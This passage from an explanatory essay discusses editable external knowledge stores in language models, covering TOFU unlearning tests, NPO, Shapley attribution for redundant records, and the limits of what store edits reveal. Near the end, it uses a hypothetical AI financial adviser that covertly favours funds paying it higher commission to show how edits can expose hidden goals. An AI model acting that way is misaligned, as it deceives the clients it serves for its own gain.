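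Editing a store can be ambiguous in a similar way, because the search may not return the altered record. In Thede and colleagues' main test, a simple keyword search put the right evidence among its first three results only about 40% of the time. But the experimenter can check the lookup log and discard the attempts in which the search didn't return the altered record.

Any system that keeps text outside the network, including RAG, has much of this advantage. LMLM's training should also leave the core without its own copy of a fact that could conflict with the edited record. *Moir* notes that methods which leave a model's parameters alone can't truly remove information from it. But in LMLM, deleting a record should remove the fact, and a standard test can check whether it does.

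### Forgetting invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget particular people. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model first trains on all 4,000 pairs, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

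Refusing to answer isn't enough to pass, since a model could refuse and still hold the information. Maini and colleagues instead measure how strongly the model favours the truth. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and the wrong ones include romance. For each question q, they calculate

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

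Here c is a reworded version of the right answer, the w<sub>i</sub> are five wrong ones, and the exponents correct for each answer's length in tokens. R is low if the model still favours historical fiction.

They then train a comparison model without data on the authors to be forgotten, and use a statistical test to compare the two models' values of R. The p-value is low when the two sets of values clearly differ. A model meets the forgetting criterion if p is above 0.05, meaning that the test found no significant difference between it and the comparison model. A separate utility score covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general knowledge.

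None of the four training-based methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. When the model had to forget two invented authors, none of the methods met the criterion. With more authors, the versions that forgot them became nearly useless, and some produced gibberish. In one case, the damage was greatest to the knowledge most similar to what the model had to forget. Its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, while those about real authors declined less and those about general facts hardly changed.

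Negative preference optimization (NPO), a later method, trains the model away from the answers it should forget and is designed to avoid this collapse. The model forgets better with NPO, but *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that the method reduced the model's utility by 17% on average.

A model with an external store can forget facts without further training. Zhao and colleagues adapted a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to use lookups, trained it on the invented authors, and put the facts about them in its database. To make it forget 10 authors, they deleted those authors' entries. The model met the criterion for forgetting, with p above 0.05, and lost no utility. NPO reduced utility and damaged the model's answers about the other 190 authors. Feldman and colleagues obtained the same result with Co-LMLM, which they compared with five NPO runs on an ordinary network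 of the same size.

This is the clearest measured benefit of an editable store, and it is also good evidence that both cores' answers about these authors depended on the store. The cores had trained on text containing the facts they were later supposed to forget. If they had memorised those facts, they should still have favoured the true answers after the entries were deleted.

This result is weaker evidence about forgetting in general. The test could have missed a real difference, since a p-value above 0.05 doesn't rule one out and forgetting 10 authors involves only 200 questions. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the database held every fact about the authors, which is realistic for invented people but not for real ones. Their Llama model had already been through ordinary training, so its other knowledge was in its parameters, and deleting database entries would not have removed it.

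Zhao and colleagues warn that scores based on probabilities, including R, aren't directly comparable between LMLM and ordinary models, because the scores come from differently annotated text. This complicates the comparison with NPO. But the damage to NPO's answers about the remaining authors also appears in a simpler measure that doesn't use probabilities, based on how many words the generated and reference answers share.

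### Records that cover for each other

Deleting one record at a time can give misleading results when several records contain the same fact. Suppose the store holds Austria under both "Graz, Country" and "Graz, Located In". Deleting either record has no effect on the answer, because the search returns the other, but deleting both would change it. Co-LMLM's store must contain many such duplicates, because it has a separate entry for every marked mention of a fact in its source text.

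*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical copy, removing any one agent seems to make no difference because its copy does the same work.

The opposite problem arises when an answer needs several records together. In the Halden Tools chain, deleting any one of the three records could stop the core from producing the answer. Each record then has an effect of 1, and the effects add up to 3 for a single answer.

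A common remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let v(S) be the probability of the answer when the store contains only the records in S. For n records, the Shapley value of record r is

$$\phi_r = \sum_{S \not\ni r} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{r\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average difference that r makes when records enter an empty store one by one, taken over every possible order. The values for all the records always add up to the total effect, but they can still hide how the records work together:

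| Records in the store | Either record is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of deleting one | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although the core depends on the records in different ways. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter has to look at the results for each combination.

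Testing every subset of the records is easy with two records, but ten records have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. An experimenter could run 1,024 tests for one important question, but could hardly do so for every question a system receives. If each of the ten records can be present, missing or altered in one particular way, the number of combinations rises to 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) says that calculating Shapley values is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

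Some methods need less computation but may not measure influence. *MaxShapley* (2025), for example, uses a language model to split an answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. This avoids running the system on every subset of sources, but a source can support an answer without having influenced it, as with a citation that is correct but unfaithful.

In practice, an experimenter can delete records one at a time and in pairs, which takes 55 runs for ten records, and delete known duplicates together. This would miss the effect of three records that can each replace the others.

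### Different methods, same answers

Even a complete set of results might not show how the core reaches its answers. Suppose the store lists Halden Tools as founded in 1950 and Brandt Optics as founded in 1962, and someone asks which firm is older. One core compares the full years, and another compares only the last two digits. Both answer "Halden Tools". The experimenter can change the dates hundreds of times, and the cores will agree as long as both years begin with 19. If the experimenter changes Halden Tools' date to 2004, the first core answers "Brandt Optics", while the second still answers "Halden Tools" because 04 is less than 62.

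An experimenter who suspected the shortcut could find it with one edit. But after any finite set of edits, there are still possible procedures that give the same answers on all of those edits but differ on the next one. Editing the store tests what f does with different inputs, and two different algorithms can compute the same f. Researchers could therefore still disagree about which method the modular addition networks used, even if the networks answered every question correctly.

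### What edits can't change

Facts left in the core can make an experiment misleading. If the core still contains the fact that Brandt Optics is in Graz, changing the city in the store may have no effect, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the core has memorized the whole answer. Blocking all lookups, as in the no-retrieval test of Co-LMLM, may show that the core holds the fact, but editing the store won't remove it from the core.

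Editing the store also can't change the core's skills. An experimenter could find the two-digit shortcut by changing dates, but couldn't correct it that way. Someone could add a record stating which of two firms is older, but the core would make the same mistake with the next pair.

Edits can provide evidence about goals. For the two financial advisers, an experimenter could swap the commissions of two funds and leave their fees and returns unchanged. If one adviser's recommendation moves to the other fund, that adviser is responding to commission. But deleting every commission figure from the library wouldn't make this adviser honest. It might recommend the fund with the highest fee, assuming that fund also pays the most commission. TOFU doesn't cover this kind of change, because Maini and colleagues deliberately left out the unlearning of bad behaviour and limited the test to forgetting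 people.

### Who needs to know the algorithm

Store edits can show which facts an answer depends on, and they let an operator correct or remove those facts. This is enough for some people. A man who wants a company to delete his home address needs to know that no duplicate entry or residual copy remains, not how the core combines addresses with other facts. The company can check for remaining copies by asking the model for the address in many different ways after the deletion. Similarly, an editor who corrects a date of birth only needs to know that the new date appears in answers.

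Someone who needs to predict the core's answers has more reason to care about the algorithm. Repeated edits can show how often answers follow the store, and that rate is a reasonable guide to similar questions and records but a poor one when the records change in a way the tests didn't cover. A company might test the two-digit core only on firms founded before 2000, find no errors, and get its first wrong answer when someone adds a newer firm to the store.

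The risk is greater for a store that people update every day, because the updates regularly create new combinations of facts. An operator can reduce it by repeating the tests as the store changes and choosing edits that would expose likely shortcuts. How much risk is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong answer about which firm is older is easy to correct afterwards, but a wrong drug dose may not be, so a hospital would have good reason to want to know how the core calculates the dose.
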